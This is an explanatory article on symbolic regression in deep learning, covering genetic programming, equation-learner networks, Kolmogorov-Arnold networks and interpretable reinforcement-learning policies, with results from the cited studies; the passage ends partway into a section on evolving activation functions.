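# Symbolic regression inside deep learning: activation functions, value functions and interpretable policies

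## What is symbolic regression, and where can it enter a deep learning system?

Symbolic regression is a machine learning technique that searches for a mathematical formula to fit a set of data or, in some uses, to do a job well, such as keeping a machine steady. Scientists use it mainly to look for laws in measurements. Deep learning instead fits neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units and can contain millions of adjustable weights. Networks are often accurate, but people can rarely tell from the weights what a network computes. Several research groups have therefore replaced various components of deep learning systems with formulas, hoping to get components that people can inspect.

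Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form. Someone who fits y = ax + b has already chosen a line, and the computer only finds a and b. A neural network is also a fixed form, though a very flexible one, because training usually changes the weights but not the layout. Symbolic regression treats both the structure of the expression and its constants as unknowns, as Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar (2025) explain in *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*. The user supplies building blocks such as the input variables, arithmetic operators, and perhaps exp, log and sin. Given the same data, the search might return ax + b, a·exp(bx), or an expression nobody would have thought to try. It usually scores each expression by combining its error on the data with a penalty for length.

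This freedom makes the search hard, because the number of possible formulas grows very rapidly with their length. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Practical programs return the best formula they find, which may not be the best possible. A formula can also fit the data well and still be wrong. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 algorithms, and one of its tests used Kepler's data on six planets. Under Kepler's law, a planet's period grows as its distance from the sun to the power 3/2. The closest formula that any algorithm returned was 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the rescaled distance. Its R², a score on which 1 is a perfect fit, rounded to 1.00. But the formula fails at extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the data. Because tanh levels off for large inputs, the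 formula predicts that periods stop growing far from the sun, whereas under Kepler's law they keep growing.

### One generation of genetic programming

Most symbolic regression programs use some version of genetic programming, which John Koza established in the early 1990s. The program stores each formula as an expression tree, with operators at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. In a standard control exercise, for example, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright. If θ is the pole's angle from the vertical and θ' is its angular velocity, the rule "push with force 3θ + θ'" is a tree with a plus at the top. Its two branches are a multiplication node with the leaves 3 and θ, and the single leaf θ'.

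*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) describes the whole procedure and the settings used for this pole task. The program began with 1,000 random trees. For each tree, it drew a depth of up to five, then filled the inner nodes with random operators and the leaves with variables or random constants between −20 and 20. It gave every tree a fitness value, which measures how well the formula performed. It chose parents by tournament, drawing three trees at random and taking the fittest. A mediocre formula can still win a tournament against weaker ones, which keeps some variety in the population.

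The program then swapped branches between two tournament winners, a step known as crossover. For example, if the parents are 3θ + θ' and tanh(2ρ) − θ, where ρ is the cart's position, swapping θ' with tanh(2ρ) gives the offspring 3θ + tanh(2ρ) and θ' − θ. Crossover produced 45% of each new generation. Another 5% were winners copied without change, and 10% were formulas that the program had simplified algebraically, for instance by replacing 2 + 3 with 5. A further 10% came from mutation, which here changed only the constants. The program adjusted each constant by a random amount, typically about a tenth of its size, and kept the altered copy if it did better. The remaining 30% were new random trees. The cycle ran for 1,000 generations.

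Other programs mutate the structure as well. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (Kunjir, Popova and colleagues, 2026) lists three common mutation operators. Subtree mutation swaps a branch for a random new one. Point mutation changes one node, such as a plus into a minus. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with part of that branch, so tanh(3θ + θ') might shrink to 3θ + θ'. This mutation counteracts bloat, the tendency of evolved formulas to grow without getting better.

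A formula with the right structure but the wrong constants can score worse than a poor formula with lucky constants, and selection then discards the right structure. Early genetic programming relied on random constants. In the comparison by Aldeia and colleagues, most of the best algorithms instead fit each candidate's constants by a separate numerical method. PySR, an open-source program that appears in much of the recent work, does the same. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR's core as a loop that evolves formulas, simplifies them and optimises their constants, run on several populations in parallel.

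### Complexity and the Pareto front

A search that looked only at accuracy would drift towards long formulas, so the program also needs a number for length. The usual one is complexity, a count of the nodes in the expression tree, sometimes with heavier weights for operators thought harder to read. Hein and colleagues took their weights from Eureqa, a commercial symbolic regression program:

| Element | Weight |
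|---|---|
| variable or constant | 1 |
| plus, minus, times | 1 |
| division | 2 |
| logical and, logical or | 4 |
| tanh, absolute value | 4 |
| if | 5 |

The rule 3θ + θ' has five nodes (3, ×, θ, + and θ'), each with weight 1, so its complexity is 5. The rule tanh(3θ + θ') adds one node, the function tanh, which limits the push by squeezing any number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh has weight 4, the complexity rises to 9, whereas a plain node count would give 6. The neural network that these researchers trained for the same task had two hidden layers of ten units each, and writing it out as a tree would give a complexity of 2,471.

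Someone chooses the weights by judgement before the search starts. Hein and colleagues defend this because the engineers who will receive the controller can say in advance which operations they are likely to accept. That is sensible, but the resulting number doesn't measure how well any engineer understands the formula. Readers also can't compare complexities across papers without checking how each program counts them. PySR's basic measure is the number of nodes in the tree, according to *SymTorch* (2026), a paper on extracting formulas from neural networks. Aldeia and colleagues had to convert all formulas to a common format and recount them. They applied only trivial simplification, because the simplification software sometimes made formulas longer.

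Formulas are judged on both error and complexity, so there is usually no single best one. Suppose the best formula of complexity 3 has an error of 0.50, the best of complexity 5 an error of 0.10, the best of complexity 7 an error of 0.12, and the best of complexity 9 an error of 0.08. The formula of complexity 7 can be discarded because the formula of complexity 5 is both simpler and more accurate. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of formulas for which the search found no alternative that is both simpler and more accurate. PySR returns such a front, keeping a formula only if its error is lower than that of every simpler formula on the front.

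Someone then has to choose an equation from the front, so the formula a paper presents depends on a selection rule that people chose as well as on the search. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026), a cosmology paper, accepts a front only if it contains an equation that uses the input parameter, responds to changes in it and has no constant larger than 100 in absolute value. Otherwise, the search runs again from a new random start. From an accepted front, the paper takes either the equation with the lowest error or the one at the "knee", roughly the point after which extra length improves accuracy only slightly.

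### Two other kinds of search

A neural network can also do the searching. Petersen (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, used a recurrent network, a type that processes sequences, to produce formulas one symbol (or token) at a time. The order runs from the top of the tree downwards: for 3θ + θ' the tokens are +, ×, 3, θ, θ'. At each step the network receives the parent and the sibling of the empty position and gives a probability for every token in the library. The program draws one, and continues until no branch is open. Kunjir and colleagues, who used a later version of this software, describe what follows. A numerical optimiser fits the constants, and the formula earns the score

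R = 1 / (1 + NRMSE),

where NRMSE is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the target. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.5. The program then adjusts the network so that high-scoring formulas become more probable, but it uses only the top fraction of each batch for this. The user wants one excellent formula and does not care how good the average one is.

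In newer variants, the network is trained before the search begins. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn from many pairs of data sets and formulas and then quickly propose a formula for new data. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026) reports that these formulas tend to overfit and extrapolate poorly. Large language models are another option, since they have learned scientific knowledge from text. Most such systems use a general model not trained for the task, but *SymbolicLM* (2026) introduces a collection of more than 160,000 equations for training and testing language models on symbolic regression.

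The remaining approach trains a single formula instead of searching through separate ones. The equation learner in *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) represents the formula as a small network and trains it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that all deep learning relies on. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving an expression short enough to write down as an equation.

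In practice genetic programming is still the usual choice. *AutoSINDy* (2026), a paper on finding the equations of dynamical systems, calls PySR a widely used library in the sciences and cites a recent benchmark by Brum and colleagues in which PySR recovered the correct structure of all nine systems tested. The results of Aldeia and colleagues seem less encouraging. They ran every algorithm 30 times on each of 24 data sets and found none that did best throughout. On the data sets with a known or accepted law, only one algorithm recovered a first-principles equation, and it recovered just one, the relation between the period and brightness of certain pulsating stars. The difference probably has much to do with the data. Brum and colleagues added noise to only two of their nine systems, while the data sets on physical laws had between 6 and 236 rows, many of them real measurements. A deep learning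 system is closer to the easy case, because a trained network or a simulator can produce an output for any input, as often as needed.

### The reinforcement learning that the rest needs

Many of the places where a formula can go are in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns to act from rewards. At each time step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and then receives a numerical reward. In the pole task of Hein and colleagues, the state consists of four numbers: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. The action is a force between −10 and +10 newtons, chosen every 0.025 seconds. The reward is 0 if the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the middle of the track, −1 if the pole has fallen too far or the cart has left the permitted part of the track, and −0.1 otherwise.

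The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For the pole, Hein and colleagues set it to 0.97 and summed the rewards over 100 steps, so the last reward had about 5% of the weight of the first. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and the aim is to find one with a high return. The rule 3θ + θ' is a formula policy because it is a short expression rather than a neural network.

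A value function gives the return to be expected from each state. Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, build on the equation that the best possible value function must satisfy, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of a state equals the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state to which that action leads:

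V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s⁺) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action and s⁺ is the next state. Suppose γ is 0.97, a push to either side earns −0.1, and V assigns −2 to the state after a push left and −1 to the state after a push right. The right-hand side is then −2.04 for left and −1.07 for right, so right is the better action and V(s) should be −1.07. If the function gives −1.30 for s, the gap of 0.23 is the Bellman error at that state.

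The calculation requires a way to predict where each action leads. Kubalík and colleagues assume that a model of the system, such as a simulator, is available. If there is none, one can learn a world model, which predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. Hein and colleagues trained neural networks on recorded data to make these predictions, because testing bad controllers on a real turbine is too dangerous or expensive.

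### Where a formula can go

The smallest place a formula can enter is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. There, the formula is a line of algebra repeated in every unit. A formula can also serve as all or part of the world model. Mower and colleagues, for example, kept the textbook equations of a robot arm and used symbolic regression for the part of the joint torques that those equations miss. A formula can be the value function, as in the symbolic value iteration of Kubalík and colleagues, or the policy, as in the evolved controllers of Hein and colleagues. It can be the reward from which a neural network learns to act. It can also replace part of a trained network, as in *SymTorch*.

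Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to classify these uses in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. They listed activation functions, value functions and interpretable policies in model-based reinforcement learning as earlier applications, and added learned rewards, which were new to their knowledge. The grouping is useful, but its first entry is misleading. For activation functions, it cites *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, in which Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) were not looking for a better activation function. They extended the equation learner, in which people choose mathematical operators as the activation functions before training, and training decides which connections to keep. The resulting formula described data, and in the robot experiment it served as a world model by predicting how the robot would move.

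What a person can learn from a formula depends on where it is used in the system. A policy written as a formula is the complete rule for acting, so anyone who understands it can work out the action for any state by hand. If the formula is a value function, they still need a model to compare all the actions. If it is the reward, a neural network still chooses the actions, and if it is an activation function, the network still has all its weights. It is therefore easy to confuse three claims: that a formula is short, that people understand it, and that they understand the system around it. The complexity count directly measures only how short the formula is.

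### Copying a network or doing the task

There are two ways to get a formula policy. In distillation, a neural network is trained first, and a formula is then fitted to its outputs. The formula's score is the error between its action and the network's action on a set of states. In direct search, each formula is scored by how well it does the task. Hein and colleagues did both for the pole. For distillation, they recorded 70,000 pairs of states and actions from a trained network. For direct search, they let each candidate formula control the pole in the world model for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, and used the average return as its fitness. Scoring a single formula this way takes 100,000 simulated steps.

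A formula that closely copies a good controller can still control badly, for at least two reasons. First, the copying error is an average over states, so a formula can have a low error and still go wrong in the few states where the pole is about to fall. Second, the recorded states come from the network's own runs. Once the copy makes a slightly different push, it reaches states that the network never visited and that the data doesn't cover. A direct search avoids both problems because any formula that drops the pole gets a bad score, whatever the cause. It can also find a simple strategy that the network does not use. Its weakness is that it relies on a world model, and a formula may score well by exploiting the model's mistakes. On the three control tasks that Hein and colleagues tried, direct search did better, narrowly on the easiest and by a wide margin on the hardest.

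The same question arises for the other components, though not every case fits the division neatly. Replacing part of a trained network is copying by definition. Sheikh and colleagues judged a reward formula by how well the agent trained on it performed the task. Kubalík and colleagues scored value functions by the Bellman error, which measures neither distance to a trained network nor success at control, so they also simulated the resulting controllers and counted how often these reached the goal.

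A formula copied from a network describes that network, but the description may be inaccurate. If the network stays in use, a person reading the formula has to check how closely the two agree, and on which inputs. A formula policy found by direct search computes the actions itself, so there is no network to compare it with, and the reader only has to check whether the actions are good.

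## Can a network be built so that a formula can be read from it?

A formula fitted to a trained network may describe that network badly. Some researchers avoid this problem by building the network from the operators that appear in formulas, so that they can read the formula directly from the trained network. Any neural network can be written as an equation, but the equation is usually far too long to read, as with the controller network in the pole task, which had a complexity of 2,471. A readable network needs familiar functions and very few connections.

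### The equation learner

Each layer of an ordinary network forms weighted sums of its inputs and then applies one activation function, such as tanh, to every sum. The equation learner (EQL) of Martius and Lampert also forms weighted sums, but applies different functions to them in different units. An identity unit passes its sum on unchanged, while other units take the sine or the cosine. A product unit multiplies two weighted sums. Stacked layers nest these functions. To compute x₂·cos(2πx₁), for example, a cosine unit in the first hidden layer computes cos(2πx₁), an identity unit in the same layer passes on x₂, and a product unit in the second hidden layer multiplies the two.

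Martius and Lampert chose functions they expected to find in the equations of physics. They left out bell-shaped functions that respond only near one point, because these cannot extrapolate. They also left out logarithms and square roots, which are undefined for negative inputs. Each product has only two factors, so the number of layers limits the degree of any polynomial. The 2016 version included sigmoids, the S-shaped functions used in older networks, but training usually switched them off because the physical equations did not contain them.

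It is wrong to say that this work estimates activation functions, as Sheikh and colleagues do, because people choose the functions in advance. Training determines which units stay in use, so in a loose sense it selects activation functions from a list, but a sine unit computes a sine throughout training.

Gradient descent alone would leave almost every weight slightly different from zero, and the formula would have hundreds of terms. Martius and Lampert therefore add an L1 penalty to the squared error. This penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all weights, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes weights that contribute little to zero. They apply it in only one of three phases:

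- For the first quarter of training there is no penalty. An early penalty tends to trap weights at zero before they have had a chance to change sign.
- From then until 95% of the way through, the penalty is on, and most connections fade out.
- In the last 5%, the penalty is off again, but every weight smaller than 0.001 in size stays at exactly zero. The remaining weights can now move to their correct values. Under the penalty they would all come out slightly too small.

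With one hidden layer, the whole run takes 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), so the changes come at epochs 2,500 and 9,500.

### Adding division

The first EQL could not divide, although many physical equations contain a fraction. Division is awkward for gradient descent because a/b and its slope grow without limit as b approaches zero. A single unlucky denominator can throw the weights far off course. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius dealt with this by allowing division only in the last layer and only by positive numbers. Their division unit computes

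h(a, b) = a/b if b > θ, and 0 otherwise,

where θ is a small threshold. A penalty of max(θ − b, 0) pushes the denominator back up whenever it falls below the threshold. The threshold shrinks as training goes on, following

θ(t) = 1/√(t + 1),

where t is the epoch. It starts at 1, reaches 0.1 after 99 epochs and 0.01 after 9,999, so the unit gradually turns into true division. The restriction to positive denominators costs less than it seems to. If a denominator is always negative, the network can reverse the signs of numerator and denominator. It can't represent a fraction whose denominator changes sign, such as 1/x on both sides of zero, but measured quantities in a real system do not go to infinity either.

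A formula's denominator might still be safe on the training data but reach zero just outside it, so every 50 epochs the training procedure draws random inputs from the whole range in which people will later use the formula. It has no correct outputs for these inputs, so it only penalises denominators below the threshold and outputs with an absolute value above 10 (the expected outputs lie between −3 and 3). The method therefore uses some information about the region outside the data, namely where it is and roughly how large the outputs there can be.

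### One formula worked through

One of the test formulas was

y = sin(πx₁) / (x₂² + 1).

The researchers sampled 10,000 points with both inputs between −1 and 1 and added a little noise. A network with one hidden layer is enough. That layer has 40 units, ten each of identity, sine, cosine and product. Each product unit takes two weighted sums of the two inputs and every other unit takes one, so the layer forms 50 sums and needs 100 weights. The last layer needs 80 more, 40 for the numerator and 40 for the denominator.

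Only five of these 180 weights are needed. One sine unit takes only x₁, with weight π. One product unit takes x₂ with weight 1 on both of its inputs, which gives x₂². In the last layer, the numerator takes the sine unit and the denominator takes the product unit, each with weight 1. The "+ 1" comes from the bias, a constant that every weighted sum can include. The other 38 units are not used, and anyone can read the formula from the remaining connections. Other weights also work, since 2·sin(πx₁) / (2x₂² + 2) is the same function.

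All 10 runs recovered the formula, each from different random starting weights. Eureqa missed it in four cases out of five.

Each of these runs involved many networks, because nobody knows the right penalty strength or the right number of layers in advance. The researchers tried 26 values of λ and three depths, and then had to choose one trained network. The obvious criterion is the error on validation data, which are points held back from training. But validation points come from the same range as the training data, where a wrong formula can fit just as well as the right one. Sahoo and colleagues therefore combined two quantities and took the network with the lowest value of

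0.5·v² + 0.5·s².

Here v is the validation error and s is the number of units still in use, both rescaled from 0 to 1 across all candidates. By Occam's razor, if cos(x) and 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 fit about equally well, cos(x) is more likely to be the law. Martius and Lampert had earlier combined ranks instead of values, which worked less well because networks with nearly identical errors still got different ranks.

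### Prediction outside the training range

Finding the right formula lets a network extrapolate beyond its training data. Martius and Lampert showed this first on a simple pendulum, using training data with angles and angular velocities between −2 and 2. Inside that range, EQL and an ordinary network both had errors close to the noise level of 0.01. When the test range extended to ±4, EQL's error was 0.016 and the ordinary network's was 0.364. EQL had found sin(−x₁) and 0.103x₂, which are correct apart from a small error in the constant, so they also work outside the training range. The ordinary network had only learned to match the curve where it had data.

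A harder case is a pendulum hanging from a cart on a spring. Its equations of motion have sin²(x₂) + 1 in the denominator, where x₂ is the pendulum's angle. Sahoo and colleagues report the following median errors over 10 runs:

| Method | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EQL with division | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| EQL without division | 0.010 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary network | 0.012 | 0.18 |
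| Eureqa | 0.012 | 0.19 |

Inside the training range, the methods had almost the same error. Outside it, the median error of EQL with division was a third of the ordinary network's, while EQL without division, which still had sines and products, was barely better than the ordinary network. So the benefit came from being able to express the true equation. However, EQL with division was less reliable than its median suggests. Its error outside the range varied from 0.04 to 4.20, and one run in ten did badly. For comparison, always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.96. The ordinary network was never very good outside the range, but its errors stayed between 0.18 and 0.19.

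The same researchers then used EQL as the world model for a control task. A pole hangs down from a cart, and the controller must swing it up and balance it. They trained EQL on only one 20-second run with random pushes, and used a second run with somewhat stronger random pushes to select the network. In these runs the pole mostly swung around near the bottom. At every time step, the controller used the learned equations to simulate 1,000 random sequences of pushes, picked the one with the best predicted outcome, and carried out its first push. With EQL, the cart swung up and balanced the pole in most cases. With an ordinary network as the world model, the pole swung around but never came close to balancing. The upright position lay far outside the training data, so the equations had to be right about states that nobody had recorded. This was easier because the cart was simulated and followed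 equations that EQL can express, which a real cart with sticky wheels might not.

### When the search misses the formula

The longest of the hand-written test formulas was

y = ½·[sin(πx₁) + cos(2x₂·sin(πx₁)) + x₂x₃x₄].

EQL and Eureqa each found the formula in about half the runs. EQL needed 40 points from outside the training range, with their correct outputs, to do even this well. Sahoo and colleagues used these points only to choose among the trained networks. They also generated eight random expressions from EQL's own building blocks, so that it could always express the correct answer. Without the 40 points, EQL missed most of the eight. With them, its median error outside the range was 0.04 or less for six expressions, but it still failed on the other two.

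The cart-pendulum errors in the table above also depend on such points. This weakens the case for extrapolation somewhat, though the ordinary network had the same help and gained little from it. Forty points are few, but they may be hard to get. Sahoo and colleagues give as one reason for extrapolation that a robot may be safe to operate only in part of its range. The extra points would then come from outside that part, where an engineer would rather not collect data.

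Once the 40 points were available, counting the units made the selection worse, and the researchers dropped the count. They suspect that it is a misleading measure of simplicity, because trigonometric identities allow a network to write the same function with more terms that are easier to find. The earlier paper has an example of the opposite error, in which the selection rule chose a wrong formula because it was shorter. One of that paper's test formulas multiplied x₂ by a cosine, which takes two hidden layers and at least six units. EQL instead returned a sum of a sine and a cosine that needed only one hidden layer and five units. The sum was a good approximation for x₂ between −2 and 2, and it also passed the extrapolation test.

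Martius and Lampert also fitted EQL to the X-ray energies of the chemical elements, which depend on interactions between many electrons and have no closed-form solution. They trained it on elements up to number 91 and predicted those from 92 to 100. EQL did about as well as support vector regression, a standard black-box method, but returned formulas that a physicist could examine. When the selection took simplicity into account, EQL returned the known approximate law that energy grows with the square of the atomic number.

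*Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) makes some of these conditions precise for a family of networks that includes EQL, applied to equations that describe change in space and time. They prove that if the network can express a law consistent with the system, such a law emerges in the limit of complete, noise-free measurements. To conclude that it is the true law, they must also assume, in effect, that no other law could have produced the same measurements. The proof concerns the best solution to the fitting problem, which gradient descent may not find. On one of the formulas in the 2016 paper, 9 of 10 runs got stuck on an approximation built from cosines, and removing the cosine units was enough for the network to find the right answer.

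### A readable part inside a larger network

Many interesting inputs are pictures or recordings, for which no short formula exists. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) used EQL as one component of a larger system in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*. EQL learns by gradient descent, so all the parts can train together. Genetic programming does not allow this because it provides no gradient to pass back to the other parts.

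In one experiment, the system saw two images of handwritten digits and had to output their sum. An image-recognition network, the encoder, turned each image into a single number z, and an EQL network turned the two numbers into a prediction. The training data contained only the sums, never the individual digits. The formula that came out was

ŷ = −1.809z₁ − 1.802z₂ + 9.

This formula doesn't look like addition, because nothing in training forces z to equal the digit. Kim and colleagues plotted z against the true digits and found that each digit was roughly −1.788z + 4.519. Adding two such expressions gives −1.788z₁ − 1.788z₂ + 9.04, which is close to the formula above. The system had learned to add, but a reader needs both the plot and the formula to see it.

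They then trained the system only on pairs with a sum below 15 and tested it on the rest. The comparison system had the same encoder followed by an ordinary network with ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero and leave others unchanged. On sums below 15, the EQL version was right 92% of the time and the ReLU version 93%. On sums of 15 or more, the EQL version was right 87% of the time and the ReLU version 0.8%. Both encoders had seen every digit from 0 to 9 in training, so the ReLU version failed in the part that combined the numbers. This is probably the clearest demonstration that one readable component can change how a whole network extrapolates. The system is still only partly readable, because the encoder is an ordinary network and the formula can't explain why it might mistake a 7 for a 1.

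In another experiment, with a weight on a spring, the encoder took the motion as input and produced one number, z, which EQL used to predict the next position and velocity. The learned formula for the velocity, v, contained the terms 0.0037vz and 0.0133z². Kim and colleagues recognised the first as a correction that makes the prediction more accurate, and attributed the second to incomplete training or stray interactions between network weights. Although the spurious term had the larger coefficient, they could tell the two apart because they already knew the physics. A scientist studying an unknown system would find this harder.

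Kim and colleagues also counted how often EQL alone finds simple functions, with 20 attempts at each. It found x² in 60% of attempts, sin(2πx) in 45%, and exp(−x²) in 5%. A different penalty, which approximates a direct count of the non-zero weights, raised these rates to 75%, 85% and 15%, but lowered the rate for x³ from 30% to 5%. They argue that one success in 20 is enough, because training takes less than a minute and the correct equation can be recognised by its far lower error outside the training range. This is reasonable for their tests, where they could compute the correct outputs anywhere, but with real measurements, identifying the equation this way again requires data from outside the training range.

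### Networks that do learn their activation functions

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, in which every connection has its own activation function and training determines that function's shape. The units only add up their inputs. An ordinary network instead has a trainable weight on each connection and a fixed function in each unit.

The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It says that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

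f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. Multiplication shows how this can work. Since xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²), a network can form the sums x + y and x² + y², square the first, halve both and subtract. The theorem was long thought useless for machine learning, because the functions it guarantees may be too jagged to learn. Liu and colleagues hope that the smooth functions of science rarely need such pathological pieces, particularly if the network has more layers than the theorem's two.

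Each function in a KAN is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, plus one fixed curve:

φ(x) = w_b·b(x) + w_s·Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x).

Each Bᵢ is a small bump that is zero except on a few neighbouring intervals of a grid, so changing the coefficient cᵢ changes the curve only there. The fixed part b(x) is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth function similar to ReLU. A finer grid allows a more accurate curve. But beyond the edge of the grid all the bumps are zero and only the fixed part remains, so there is no particular reason to expect a KAN to extrapolate well before named functions replace the splines.

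Liu and colleagues illustrate the replacement with data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). It starts with two inputs, five hidden units and one output, which makes 15 connections and 15 splines. A penalty on the average size of each function, and another that favours concentrating the work in few functions, make four of the five hidden units unnecessary. Pruning removes any unit whose strongest incoming or outgoing function is below 0.01. Three connections remain, and their plots look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user either recognises these shapes or asks the software for suggestions. For each chosen function f, the software fits four constants so that the curve is approximately

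c·f(ax + b) + d.

The constants allow for shifts and changes of scale. After some more training of the constants alone, the network reads 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

Liu and colleagues see their method as having an advantage over ordinary symbolic regression because the user can watch and intervene at every stage, whereas a search program only returns a success or a failure. A user who knows the field can steer the process towards plausible functions, but the final formula then depends partly on what the user expected to see.

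### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs fit mathematical functions more accurately than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. However, a KAN needs more computation per parameter. The formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) imply that a typical KAN connection (cubic splines on five intervals) has 11 parameters and takes 262 arithmetic operations, while a connection in an ordinary network has one parameter and takes two operations. At the same number of parameters, the KAN therefore does about twelve times as much computing. *PowerMLP* (2024) gives a similar ratio.

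Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks on eight function-fitting tasks from the original KAN paper. At equal parameter counts, the KAN did better on seven. At equal computation, the two were about level, with the KAN ahead on two tasks and behind on one. The ordinary network generally did better on other kinds of data, leading on six of eight tabular data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets.

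They also put spline activation functions into an ordinary network. On the function-fitting tasks, this network matched or beat the KAN every time. The KAN's advantage on these tasks therefore seems to come from its flexible activation functions and to depend little on placing them on the connections. On images, the splines hardly helped and required more computation. The tests did not cover whether standard networks gain from activation functions found by a search, and they did not measure readability. An ordinary network with splines may fit a function as well as a KAN does and still be harder to turn into a formula, because it has weights to interpret in addition to the curves.

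More recent comparisons also find disadvantages to KANs, but these depend on how the networks are sized. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) tested KANs and ordinary networks on 12 classification data sets. The KANs had roughly 16 times as many parameters. They took more than 30 seconds to train, while ordinary networks rarely took more than five, and they often needed over 100 milliseconds for a prediction instead of three. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), by contrast, the best KAN was much smaller than the best ordinary network and trained faster, but it was slightly and consistently less accurate. On this evidence, someone who wants only predictions has little reason to choose a KAN, except perhaps for smooth functions and small models, so the case for KANs depends largely on the quality of the formulas they produce.

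### How reliable is the translation into a formula?

The example with exp(sin(πx) + y²) is favourable because each spline matches a simple, named function and the data is clean. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that, in general, accurate predictions do not ensure that the learned curves resemble any simple function. Many combinations of curves can produce the same output, and training does not favour the combination made of named functions.

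More than one formula can closely fit even a simple curve. Between −0.5 and 0.5, cos(x) and 1 − x²/2 never differ by more than 0.003, so a spline learned on that interval cannot be used to distinguish them. At x = 3, however, the cosine is −0.99 and the parabola is −3.5. Such close matches become common when each function has four free constants, and the choice between them determines how the formula extrapolates.

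Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested how much this matters in practice. The usual automatic method picks the best-fitting named function for each spline separately. The researchers ran it on physics equations from a standard benchmark, varying the random seed, network width, penalty and pruning schedule one at a time. Small changes often led to different functions and a different final formula. Someone who ran the method once would get a definite-looking equation, with no sign that another seed would have produced a different one. Errors also build up, because a slightly wrong function in an early layer changes the inputs of every later layer.

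They instead judge each candidate function by its effect on the whole network. The procedure takes the most important connection that is still a spline, tries every function in the library there, trains the whole network briefly after each substitution, and keeps the function that gives the lowest overall error. Then it moves to the next connection. This is slow, since 15 connections with 20 candidate functions and 50 training steps per trial would take 15,000 steps. In the best case, it reduced the median test error by 99.8% compared with fitting each connection separately, and the formulas were generally more consistent from run to run.

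The 99.8% is a maximum over several experiments, and a lower error does not by itself mean that the formula is right. Sovrano and colleagues also switched off the optional preference for simpler functions in the method they compared against, because hand-assigned simplicity scores can decide near-ties arbitrarily. It is therefore unclear how well separate fitting would do with that preference on. The finding that the formula varies with the seed matters more to anyone who wants to read a law from a KAN, and is a reason to run the conversion several times before believing the result.

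Other changes aim to make the translation easier from the start. *KAN-SR* (2025) adds units that multiply, so the network no longer has to express a product as a difference of squares over several layers. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* includes named functions during training instead of fitting them afterwards. Sovrano and colleagues tested a faster variant of their method in which each connection holds a weighted mixture of all the named functions and training gradually settles on one. These designs come close to EQL, which uses named functions from the beginning and only chooses among them during training.

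Unlike EQL, a KAN can keep a spline on a connection that no named function fits. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Bessel function, a standard function in physics that a symbolic search will not find unless someone has put it in the library. A KAN can still approximate it with a spline. The equation then contains a plotted curve, which may be enough for the reader to recognise the function but doesn't show how it behaves outside the plotted range.

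## Does searching for new activation functions improve networks or explain them?

Most networks apply the same activation function in every hidden unit, and people designed most of the functions in common use. EQL and KANs vary the functions within a network so that a reader can extract a formula from it. Other researchers have searched for a single new function to replace ReLU throughout an ordinary network and make it more accurate. The result is often a short formula, but a function that improves accuracy doesn't necessarily make the network easier to understand, so claims about accuracy and interpretability need separate evidence.

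### Every candidate needs a trained network

A candidate activation function is usually an expression tree whose only variable is x, the weighted sum that enters a unit. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions*, Bingham, Macke and Miikkulainen (2020) built their simplest trees from two functions of x and one operator that combines them. They had 24 functions, such as x², sin(x) and tanh(x), and six operators, so they could test all 24 × 24 × 6 = 3,456 possible trees. They used evolution to search a larger space of more than 41 billion candidates, each made by joining three of these trees.

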